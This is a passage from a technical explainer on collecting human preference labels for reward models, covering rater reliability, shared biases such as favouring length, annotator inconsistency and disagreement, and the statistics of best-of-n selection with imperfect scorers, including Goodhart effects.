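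Training a reward model to be more accurate than its raters still takes a lot of data. The 2020 reward model ranked summaries about as well as a single labeller after training on roughly 65,000 comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of the data added about 1.1 points of accuracy. In the running example, a model that is as accurate as the average of two raters scores three points higher, when tested against single labels, than a model that is only as accurate as one rater. At 1.1 points per doubling, that improvement would take more than six times as many comparisons. A larger model would also help, since doubling the model's size added about 1.8 points.

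### More pairs or more labels per pair

A developer who can afford 30,000 labels could label 30,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs three times. Three labels per pair give a more accurate verdict on each pair, but more pairs are usually better for training a reward model. Even a perfect verdict on one pair doesn't show which of the many differences between the two answers mattered. Labelling more pairs helps show which ones did, and it also averages out rater errors.

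The averaging method puts a number on this. If each pair has k labels and we use the average vote, the pair is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × κ)

pairs with one label each, where κ is the kappa coefficient for the labels. In the running example κ is 0.44, so a pair with three labels is worth 1.6 single-label pairs at three times the labelling cost. The 10,000 pairs with three labels each would therefore train the model about as well as 16,000 pairs with one label. Even unlimited labels would make a pair worth only 2.3 single-label pairs.

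When raters barely agree, each label is so noisy that a second one on the same pair adds almost as much as a label on a new pair. In *TASTE*, two designers agreed on 57.6% of pairs of graphic designs, which gives a κ of about 0.15. At that level, a pair with three labels is worth 2.3 pairs with one label each.

The balance also depends on the cost of a new pair. By the same formula, labelling every pair twice is worthwhile if producing a new pair costs more than 2κ/(1 − κ) times as much as a label. This threshold is 1.6 in the running example and about 0.4 for the graphic designs. Chatbot answers are cheap to generate, while the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project estimated that each labelled pair cost between 10 and 70 cents, so single labels suit chatbots. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible. Repeated labels make more sense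 when new pairs are scarce or costly, for instance if they come from rare medical cases or need professional designers.

A developer can also repeat labels only where they are most useful. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) study how to rank every pair in a fixed pool correctly with as few labels as possible. After each round of labelling, they estimate a likely range for the score difference of every pair. They direct new labels to the pairs whose range includes zero, because the order of those pairs, which are often near-ties, is still in doubt. In their tests, this method used labels more efficiently than existing ones. Near-ties matter less to a developer who only wants good outputs, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal answers barely lowers quality.

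When people pick outputs directly from their own ratings, repeated ratings are the main remedy for random error. The random error in one answer's rating is unrelated to the error in another's, so ratings of other answers can't help correct it. Suppose a company has 1,000 answers, wants the best 100, and can pay for 7,000 ratings, each with R = 0.64. It should collect seven ratings of each answer, which would make about 80% of its picks correct, compared with 56% for one rating each. If it were instead training a reward model with 7,000 preference labels, it would usually do better to label 7,000 different pairs.

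## Errors and disagreements that more labels do not remove

Repeated ratings and additional pairs reduce random error. They do not correct a mistake that most raters make in the same direction, or settle a disagreement between people who want different things.

### Four parts of a rating

The basic model divides a rating into true quality and error. Each of these has two parts:

rating = usefulness + shared error + personal taste + random error

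Usefulness is what the developer wants to measure. Shared error is a mistake that raters have in common, such as overrating long answers. Usefulness and shared error together make up true quality, the average of unlimited ratings. Personal taste is one rater's consistent difference from that average, such as a preference for bullet points. Random error is whatever changes when the same person rates the same answer again.

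The variances below fit the running example and the earlier case in which true quality correlates at 0.90 with usefulness. The split between taste and random error is only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the four parts are unrelated.

| Part of the rating | Variance | Effect on agreement between raters | Effect on one rater's consistency | Do more raters average it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
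| Usefulness | 0.52 | Raises it | Raises it | No |
| Shared error | 0.12 | Raises it | Raises it | No |
| Personal taste | 0.16 | Lowers it | Raises it | Yes |
| Random error | 0.20 | Lowers it | Lowers it | Yes |

Two people's ratings correlate at 0.52 + 0.12 = 0.64, while one person's repeated ratings correlate at 0.80 because that person's taste stays the same. The difference of 0.16 is the variance due to taste, so developers can estimate it by asking raters to repeat some of their ratings. Usefulness and shared error affect both correlations in the same way, so separating them requires outside evidence, such as checking an answer's facts or running its code.

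If shared error grows while the other three parts stay the same, the ratings become more reliable and less valid.

| Variance of shared error | R | One rater's correlation with usefulness | Unlimited raters' correlation with usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

The raters in the bottom row agree with each other most, but an unlimited number of them would track usefulness no better than one rater in the second row.

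### The preference for longer answers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, lists two common errors in preference data that raters could easily share. Longer answers look more helpful, and people may prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. Its suggested remedies include fact-checking, expert labels and evaluations that control for length.

Stiennon and colleagues tested their summarisation reward model for a bias towards length. Labellers improved summaries with small edits, and other people compared each edited summary with the original without knowing which was which. When the edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time (an appendix gives 76.2% and 66.0%). When the edit lengthened the summary, people preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time and the reward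 model scored it higher 89.2% of the time.

Error shared by the raters can't fully explain this result, because the reward model undervalued shorter summaries more than people did. The model may have learned to use length as a shortcut if the better summary in its training pairs was usually the longer one. More pairs in which the shorter summary is better could correct that, but not any excessive preference for length among the raters themselves.

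A preference for length is not always an error. Labellers scored the first three sentences of news articles 6.23 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.54 for human-written summaries, which were much shorter. Adjusting for length reduced the 6.23 to 5.68, so length accounts for about four fifths of the difference. But longer summaries also cover more of the article. The researchers examined 20 cases where labellers strongly preferred the opening sentences, and in 13 of them the human-written summary had left out a key point.

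### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations do not record a preference. They draw on survey research from the 1960s in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost random answers. They looked for similar behaviour in AI datasets by comparing ratings that the same annotator had given to identical or similar items.

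PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, contains 44 cases where the same person scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average difference was 35 points. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, as 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 89 and then 15 to an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching.

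Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the annotator probably had no preference to report. They called another 14 "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, one annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like carelessness, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

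These cases don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Their estimates of prevalence in PRISM also conflict. In one, 19.9% of similar pairs were inconsistent, and in another, which used the same similarity threshold but a much larger set of pairs, 54.9% were. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs behind the lower figure had identical replies, so in the rest the annotator may have been right to give different scores.

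If the greeting's scores varied only by chance, the variation would average out over enough annotators, but errors that lean in one direction would remain. The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains an example of each. Its annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent apart from wording.

| Subject of the two prompts | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording |
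|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs executives' education | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Individual annotators were about equally inconsistent on the app and the reactor. Their differences on the app went in both directions and nearly cancelled, but they rated the first wording of the reactor prompt 15 points higher on average, and one annotator rated the two versions 100 and 0. More annotators would measure this gap more precisely but would not close it. The gap may not be entirely an error. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and "ignoring alarms" in the first version may reasonably sound worse than "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms" in the second.

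### The 13-point difference in harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators were more lenient. When they split the PluriHarms annotators at the median of an inconsistency measure, the more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average. Across annotators, inconsistency and average harm rating correlated at −0.65.

Averaging can't remove a difference like this. If the halves are equal in size, the average over all annotators settles 6.6 points below the consistent half's average, however many people from the same mix rate each prompt. A prompt that the consistent half rates at 54 would then fall below a cut-off of 50. The paper's abstract describes filtering as shifting mean ratings by over 13 points, but 13.19 is the gap between the halves, so removing one half would shift the overall mean by only about half as much.

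It is less clear that the lenient annotators were inconsistent. The measure divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance expected from random sets of that person's ratings. It doesn't use repeated ratings. Suppose a theme has five prompts of increasing severity. One person rates them 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, and another rates them 10, 30, 50, 80 and 100. The second person's ratings vary much more and are lower on average, but both people might give the same ratings next month. The 13-point gap could therefore partly reflect lasting differences in strictness.

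To test whether the gap changes verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with a rating of 50 as the cut-off. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of majority labels but don't explain how they calculated this. The 28 changes together would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the figure comes from this total, removing the less consistent annotators flipped only about 11%. Removing a random half would probably flip some close verdicts too, but the paper gives no figure for this.

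A uniform difference in strictness matters less for choosing the best output than for deciding whether an output is harmful. Lowering every score by 13 points leaves the ranking unchanged. A directional error changes the ranking only if it affects some candidates more than others, as a preference for longer outputs does.

### Replies to objections

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some statistical models are designed to handle these inconsistencies, for instance by estimating each annotator's reliability, but argue that different problems need different remedies. A developer should exclude a rating with no preference behind it, but should rewrite a question if its wording changes people's answers. They also argue that not all errors average out in large datasets, because some depend systematically on the content or wording.

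The researchers found that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, which suggests that inattention doesn't fully explain them. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the researchers' inconsistency measure, so developers couldn't easily use these traits to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

One proposal is to repeat 5–8% of each annotator's items. In its example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeated items can reveal random error, but not a rater's consistent tendency to overrate long answers. They also can't reveal that one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, if each applies the same meaning every time.

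Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent annotators improves a reward model. They also leave open how common these problems are in other datasets.

### Lasting differences of taste

Zhang and colleagues studied why people disagree about chatbot answers in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. They called a pair contested if annotators preferred different answers, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Contested pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers read 50 contested pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair.

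| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

They conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, even though earlier research had found that raters favour longer answers overall. Length can therefore lead both to errors that raters share and to disagreements based on personal taste.

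The study probably overstates how much disagreement comes from lasting differences in taste. The researchers inferred the causes from the text of the answers, without asking the annotators or having them judge the same pairs again. Someone with no settled view on length could easily choose the long answer one day and the short one the next. In the small repeat test described earlier, people made the same choice only 68% of the time. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, similarly notes that its own two-to-one splits could reflect a real difference in standards or one person misreading the post.

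The reward models still scored one answer well above the other when annotators disagreed, whatever the cause of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on HelpSteer2 to predict helpfulness scores averaged over annotators. Its scores for the two answers in a pair differed by 1.57 on average when annotators agreed on which was better, and by 1.22 when they disagreed. When some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the average difference was 1.34, or 85% of the difference when annotators agreed.

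They also tested whether a small score difference could identify strongly contested pairs. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, every standard reward model scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every annotator's label instead of a combined label did not help. In theory, a model trained on every label should predict an even split when opinion is evenly divided, but these models apparently could not tell from the text which answers would divide people. A single score per answer also can't distinguish two answers that everyone finds equally good from two that each have passionate supporters.

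A reward model can instead predict a range of opinions about each answer. Zhang and colleagues trained one version to estimate both the average score and how much annotators' scores would vary. On MultiPref, it scored 0.62 at identifying contested pairs, compared with 0.46 for a standard model trained on combined labels, and it predicted preferences just as accurately. A version that predicted the probability of each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These results are far from perfect, but a developer could use such a model to flag some answers for closer review.

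### The case against selecting raters for agreement

Some critics of peer review have argued that reviewers should not be chosen or trained to agree. As Bartoš and Martinková summarise the argument, reviewers may disagree because they come from different backgrounds and attend to different aspects of an application.

Suppose an answer's usefulness depends equally on accuracy and clarity, which are uncorrelated. If one rater judges only accuracy and another judges only clarity, both without error, their ratings are uncorrelated, but their average tracks usefulness perfectly. Two raters who both judge only accuracy, also without error, would agree perfectly, so a developer who selected raters for agreement would choose them over the first pair, even though their average would correlate with usefulness at just 0.71.

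The usual reply is that unreliability limits how useful even a perfectly valid measure can be. Each specialist's rating alone correlates with usefulness at only 0.71, so selecting outputs using one rating per output would work badly. Low agreement also doesn't prove that raters differ in useful ways, because two people rating by coin toss would also have a correlation of zero. Developers could distinguish useful variety from noise by collecting separate ratings of accuracy and clarity and checking whether raters agree on each.

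The argument for variety among raters is stronger when the ratings train a reward model. Even if each pair gets only one label, some labels will reflect accuracy and others clarity, and the model can learn to reward both. Removing every rater who disagrees with the majority could remove one of these criteria from the training data.

### What "the best output" means when people disagree

If people have lasting differences in taste, there may be no single ranking for a reward model to learn. Suppose that, from best to worst, one group ranks three answers A, B, C, a second group of the same size ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, also with the same number of people. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model trained on all their choices would give the three answers equal scores, although nobody considers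 them equal.

One solution is to define the best output as the one with the highest average rating in a stated population. Suppose 60% of users rate a short answer 6 and a long one 5, while the other 40% rate the short answer 3 and the long one 8. The long answer wins on average, 6.2 to 4.8, although most users prefer the short one. If the first group made up 85% of users, the short answer would win narrowly. The result depends on whose ratings count and on whether strength of preference counts. Two-way preference labels do not record that strength, so a reward model trained on them would favour the short answer in both cases. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that treats such decisions as value judgements, and warns that majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

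A reward model that measures average opinion perfectly can still serve individuals poorly. In the four-part example, scores that matched the average opinion exactly would have a correlation of 0.89 with one person's lasting preferences. About 64% of the outputs these scores ranked in the top sixteenth would also be in that person's top sixteenth. Best-of-n selection can also magnify the preference of a small majority. If 60% of people prefer longer answers, selection with a reward model that reflects this preference may give everyone long answers.

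The alternative is to model groups or individuals separately. Taste then counts as part of what the model should predict, and in the example the reliability of a single rating rises from 0.64 to 0.80 if the model serves one person or a group with identical tastes. But each model has fewer labels to learn from, and the developer must know which model suits each user. Some disagreements have a simpler solution. If people disagree because a prompt is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask what the user meant, and if annotators interpret "helpful" differently, clearer instructions may help more than separate models.

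## What an imperfect scorer gains in best-of-n selection

How much best-of-n selection improves the answer a user sees depends on the number of candidates and on how closely the scores track true quality among them. The classical result is about how many picks are correct. When a system picks one answer per prompt, the size of the improvement usually matters more, because an answer that is almost the best is nearly as useful as the best one.

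### The expected gain

Suppose a scorer ranks n answers to one prompt. We can express each answer's score and true quality in standard deviations above or below the average for that prompt. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, quality splits into two parts:

quality = ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

Z is whatever the scorer fails to detect. It is a standard normal variable unrelated to the score, so picking the highest score does nothing to favour a high or low Z, and the winner's Z averages zero. The winner's expected quality is therefore ρ times its expected score. Its expected score is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, written mₙ, which gives

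expected gain = ρ × mₙ

The gain is relative to a random pick, whose expected quality is zero on this scale. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proves the formula in the same way, and its simulations with up to 16,384 candidates matched the formula to within 0.007 standard deviations.

mₙ has no simple general formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists exact values for up to 200 draws. The table uses these values to compare a perfect scorer with a single rater from the running example.

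| Candidates (n) | Gain, perfect scorer | Gain, ρ = 0.80 | Chance of picking the best, ρ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 80% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 65% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.14 | 54% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 47% |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.66 | 40% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 32% |

With 16 candidates, the rater gains 1.41 standard deviations and a perfect scorer gains 1.77. A perfect scorer would gain 1.42 from only eight candidates, so the rater's errors reduce the gain about as much as halving the number of candidates would.

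If the developer cares about usefulness and the raters share some errors, ρ has to be the correlation between the score and usefulness. In the earlier example this was 0.72 for a single rater, so the gain from 16 candidates would be 1.27 standard deviations of usefulness.

The formula also implies that, if new answers are cheap, a developer who wants one good answer should usually generate more answers before paying for repeated ratings. Four raters per answer raise ρ to 0.94, so 16 answers with four ratings each give a gain of 1.65 from 64 ratings. Rating 32 answers once each gives the same gain with half as many ratings, and rating 64 answers once each gives a gain of 1.87.

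### Correlation among answers to the same prompt

A single human rating has a ρ of √R, while a reward model's ρ also depends on its training. In both cases, ρ has to be measured across candidates for the same prompt. A scorer that recognises easy prompts can correlate highly with quality across a whole dataset and still be poor at choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

A narrow range of quality reduces the gain in two ways. If the standard deviation of true quality among the 16 answers were 0.4 instead of 0.8, a single rater's ρ would fall to 0.55, and each standard deviation gained would add half as many points on the rating scale. The expected improvement would drop from 1.13 points to 0.39.

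In Landesberg's (2026) *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. By these figures, differences between answers to the same prompt contributed only about 0.06 of the overall 0.47.

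Landesberg also calculated "recovery", the scorer's gain over random picking as a share of a perfect scorer's gain. Under the normal model, recovery equals ρ because mₙ appears in both gains and cancels. Five language models scored answers to the same sample of 500 prompts, which provides a test of this prediction.

| Scorer | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
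|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Recovery was within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation for all five scorers, although the scores were not normally distributed. The correlation across all answers overstated recovery each time. The results agree well with the formula, but five scorers are a small sample and the reference scores only approximate true quality.

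In the main test, GPT-5 recovered 21% of the possible gain, less than the 27% the formula predicts. Ties are a likely reason. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score about two thirds of the time, so chance often decided the winner. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg asked GPT-5 directly which answer was better. Ties fell from 60% to 4% of pairs, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. Some pairs included an obviously unhelpful answer, which raised both recovery figures. In a test of best-of-4 selection with a fixed budget, however, direct comparison did worse than separate scores.

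Including bad candidates can make a scorer look much better than it will be in use. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21% to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at ranking the original four answers. A 24-prompt pilot drew all its candidates from one model, which is closer to ordinary best-of-n selection. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2%. The pilot was too small to estimate recovery precisely, but it shows why a developer should measure ρ on the kind of candidates the system will produce.

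### The chance of picking the single best answer

As n grows, the expected gain rises while the chance of picking the best answer falls. At ρ = 0.80, the chance is 80% with two candidates, 47% with 16 and 32% with 100. With 1,000 candidates, it is roughly 20%, although the expected gain is 2.6 standard deviations.

Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, give an exact formula for this chance. They were studying weather, and wanted to know how often the wettest day at one station is also the wettest day at another. In terms of answers, let F(x, t) be the probability that a random candidate has both a score below x and a quality below t. One particular answer is first on both if all n − 1 others fall below it on both, which has probability F(x, t)ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging over possible scores and qualities, and adding up the chances for the n answers, gives

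chance of picking the best = n × average of F(score, quality)ⁿ⁻¹

For two candidates and normal variables, the probability that the scorer picks the better one is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, the same formula as for label accuracy. Larger n requires numerical calculation or simulation.

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* uses simulation to find the correlation a scorer needs for an even chance of picking the best candidate. The required correlation is 0.75 with 8 candidates, 0.80 with 12, 0.83 with 16 and 0.91 with 100. With more than about 11 candidates, a single rater in the running example is therefore more likely to miss the best answer than to find it.

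The chance that an imperfect scorer picks the best answer falls as n increases because the expected gap in quality between the best answer and the scorer's pick grows. A perfect scorer's pick has an expected quality of mₙ, and an imperfect scorer's pick has an expected quality of ρ × mₙ. At ρ = 0.80, the difference is 0.35 standard deviations with 16 candidates and 0.65 with 1,000. The imperfect scorer's pick can still be the best if Z, the part of its quality that the scorer doesn't detect, is high enough to close the gap. But at this ρ the standard deviation of Z is 0.6 for any n, so Z is less likely to close a larger gap.

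For any ρ below 1, the chance that the highest-scoring output is also the best one approaches zero as n grows. *Multivariate extreme value theory* (2024) gives the underlying result for two normal variables. If one exceeds a high threshold, the probability that the other exceeds its equivalent threshold approaches zero as the thresholds rise. Statisticians call this asymptotic independence. Dombry and colleagues prove that the chance of a shared maximum has a limit as n grows, and that this limit is zero exactly when the variables are asymptotically independent.

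The chance that the scorer picks the best candidate falls more slowly than 1/n, the chance for a random pick. In a simulation in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* with a correlation of only 0.25, the chance is 18% with ten candidates and 11% with 20, which is 1.8 and then 2.2 times the random chance. The page is therefore too pessimistic when it describes the chance as approaching 1/n. It also calls a shared maximum among a million draws "near-impossible" even at a correlation of 0.95, though the share-correct formula still gives about 43% for the top millionth at that correlation.

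A drop in accuracy with more candidates therefore doesn't show that a scorer has become less reliable. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of language models that judge the work of AI research agents, compared two tasks. In one, the judge scored a verified piece of work against one flawed alternative. In the other, it had to pick the verified work out of a set with four to seven flawed alternatives. Accuracy was lower in the larger sets, and the paper concludes that judge scores are less reliable for best-of-n selection. But a scorer with a constant ρ of 0.80 would drop from 80% with two candidates to 54% with eight. To find out whether the scores themselves are worse, researchers would have to compare the observed drop with the drop expected from the larger sets alone.

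### Why near-misses cost little

When a scorer misses the best of 16 answers, it usually picks another good one. At ρ = 0.80, the scorer's pick is on average 0.35 standard deviations worse than the best answer across all prompts, while a random pick is 1.77 worse. On the prompts where the scorer misses the best answer, its pick is on average about 0.66 worse.

*Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant* (David, O'Connell and Yang, 1977) derives the probability that the top-scored item is truly first, second, third and so on, and includes a table for normal variables. *Ordering of Concomitants of Order Statistics, with Applications* (Lucas, 1979) describes numerical results for nine items and correlations from 0.1 to 0.95. In every case, the top-scored item was most likely to be truly first, next most likely to be second, and so on down to last. With 16 answers and ρ = 0.80,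 the top-scored answer's average true rank is between second and third.

An imperfect scorer that finds the best of 16 answers 47% of the time, and sometimes picks much worse ones, still has an average gain of 1.41. A scorer that always picked the second-best answer would average less, at 1.28. Judging scorers only by how often they find the best answer would give this second scorer 0%, despite its gain.

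How much a near-miss matters depends on the task. If a mathematics problem has one correct answer and 15 plausible wrong ones, the second-ranked answer may be useless. Quality then isn't normally distributed, and the chance of picking a correct answer matters more than the average gain.

### Why the winning score is too high

Because of regression to the mean, the winner's score overstates its quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this "regressional Goodhart". The name refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They write the score as the true reward X plus independent noise Z (not the Z used above). If both are normal, the expected true reward for an answer with a given score is

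average true reward + (score − average score) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The final fraction is the reliability coefficient R, with X in place of true quality T and Z in place of the error E. Gao and colleagues show that the formula also holds approximately for non-normal noise that stays within narrow limits.

In the running example, the top-rated of 16 answers has an expected rating 1.77 points above the average. Multiplying by R = 0.64 gives an expected true quality 1.13 points above the average. The other 0.64 points are error. True quality has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the gain is 1.41 standard deviations, which matches the ρ formula. R converts the winner's rating advantage into expected quality on the same scale, and √R is the fraction of a perfect scorer's gain that this scorer achieves.

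The winning score need not be inflated if the scores already account for the scorer's uncertainty. Suppose a reward model outputs its best estimate of each answer's quality, so that answers with an estimate of 1 have an average true quality of 1. Its estimates will vary less than true quality does. With ρ = 0.80, the highest of 16 estimates averages 1.41 standard deviations of true quality above the mean, and so does that answer's true quality. Correcting the scale of the scores makes them more accurate but keeps their order, so best-of-n still selects the same answer.

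Landesberg's results fit this. Recalibrating the five language models' scores without changing their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but changed recovery by only 0.3 percentage points.

If this kind of error were the only problem, true quality would always rise with the score, although more slowly. Gao and colleagues sometimes saw true quality fall at high scores, and concluded that either the noise violated these assumptions or there was another problem as well.

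### How many candidates a perfect scorer would save

A developer can partly make up for a poor scorer by generating more candidates. An imperfect scorer needs n′ candidates to match a perfect scorer choosing from n, where ρ × mₙ′ = mₙ. For n = 16 and ρ = 0.80, mₙ′ must be 1.77 / 0.80 = 2.21, which takes about 45 candidates.

Reddy M and Karmakar call ρ the "exchange rate" between computation and capability. They also give a simple formula for large n, based on the approximation mₙ ≈ √(2 ln n). Substituting it on both sides gives

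ρ × √(2 ln n′) = √(2 ln n)

Squaring and rearranging gives ln n′ = (ln n) / ρ², and therefore

n′ = n^(1/ρ²)

For a single human rating, 1/ρ² is 1/R, so the exponent in the running example is about 1.56. The formula shows how quickly the number of candidates needed grows as the scorer gets worse, but it greatly overstates the number itself. At n = 16, the approximation gives an expected maximum of 2.35 instead of 1.77. The table compares the two calculations of how many candidates an imperfect scorer needs to match a perfect scorer with 16.

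| Scorer's correlation with true quality | Candidates needed, exact mₙ | Candidates needed, n^(1/ρ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 (four raters) | 21 | 24 |
| 0.88 (two raters) | 27 | 35 |
| 0.80 (one rater) | 45 | 76 |
| 0.50 | about 2,900 | 65,536 |

At ρ = 0.50, the simple formula gives 8 times too many candidates for n = 4, 15 times too many for n = 8 and 23 times too many for n = 16. The overstatement keeps growing with n, although the approximation to mₙ becomes more accurate in percentage terms, because at large n a small increase in mₙ takes many extra candidates. Reddy M and Karmakar found overstatements of 8 to 24 times in their simulations. The exact equation predicted the number needed to within 3.4%, and they recommend using it instead.

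### Tests with scores that are not normal

The exchange rate was much less accurate when Reddy M and Karmakar tested it on computer programs. The task was to find a short program, among about ten billion possibilities, that turned given inputs into the right outputs. True quality was the share of 16 test cases that a program got right. The weak scorer judged programs from simple features, such as which instructions they contained, without running them, and its scores correlated with true quality at about 0.50.

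With 4,096 candidates, the programs the scorer picked had on average 0.32 of the true quality of the best available ones. On 76% of the 120 tasks, this fraction was lower than the scorer's correlation with true quality. A stronger scorer, with a correlation of about 0.77, reached 0.59.

Even these figures somewhat overstate the gain from selection, because the measure divides the pick's quality by the best program's quality without first subtracting the quality of a random pick. Random programs scored about 0.06, the weak scorer's picks 0.18 and the best programs nearly 0.6. The weak scorer therefore captured only about a quarter of the possible gain, half of what the normal model predicts for ρ = 0.50.

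Two language models that judged real code without running it seemed to do better than the formula predicts. The weaker one had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the test results, but its picks from 32 candidates achieved 0.74 of the best candidates' quality. This ratio doesn't subtract what a random pick would achieve, which matters more here. In a related experiment on one of the two sets of coding problems, the average candidate already scored 0.81, so a random pick could also have achieved a high ratio. The researchers excluded problems on which every candidate was equally good, but 0.74 still doesn't mean the judge captured 74% of the possible gain.

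Reddy M and Karmakar suggest replacing the ordinary correlation with one based on ranks, because selection uses only the order of the scores, while the ordinary correlation also depends on their spacing. A judge that gives nearly every good program 95 or 100 can therefore have a low correlation and still put the programs in a useful order. They estimated the rank relationship, combined it with the actual distribution of true quality, and simulated the selection. The median error for the code judge was about 4 percentage points, compared with 79 with the ordinary correlation.

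For the program-search task, the rank-based version still had a typical error of about 14 points. The researchers attribute this to scoring errors that depend on features of the programs. If a combination of instructions makes bad programs score well, a search through thousands of candidates will find programs with that combination. A single correlation, ordinary or rank-based, doesn't describe such errors well.

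### How the correlation weakens among the top candidates

A scorer's correlation with true quality is lower among high-scoring answers than in the whole pool. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that it falls to zero as selection becomes stricter, but "extremely slowly" if true quality and error are both normal. If α is the share of candidates with the highest scores, the correlation among them is approximately

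1 / (ε × √(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π))

Here ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of true quality, and it equals 0.75 in the running example. The approximation is accurate only for very small α, but the normal model also gives the exact correlation. In the running example, the correlation falls from 0.80 overall to 0.63 in the top half, 0.48 in the top tenth and 0.38 in the top hundredth, and is still 0.24 in the top millionth.

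When the score correlates only weakly with true quality among the top candidates, it is a poor guide to their order, but those candidates can still be good and stricter selection can still help. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use "benign" for the case where the correlation approaches zero while expected true quality rises without limit. They prove that this happens for normal variables even if the error is related to true quality, as long as the error varies less than quality does. When error and quality are unrelated, expected quality rises by R for each point added to a high cut-off score, the same factor as in Gao and colleagues' equation.

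The result can be very different if extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when true quality is bounded and the error follows an exponential distribution, stricter selection stops improving expected quality beyond a certain point. If large errors are even more common, following a power law with a thicker tail than that of true quality, the correlation between score and true quality can become negative among the top candidates, in which case stricter selection makes the picks worse.

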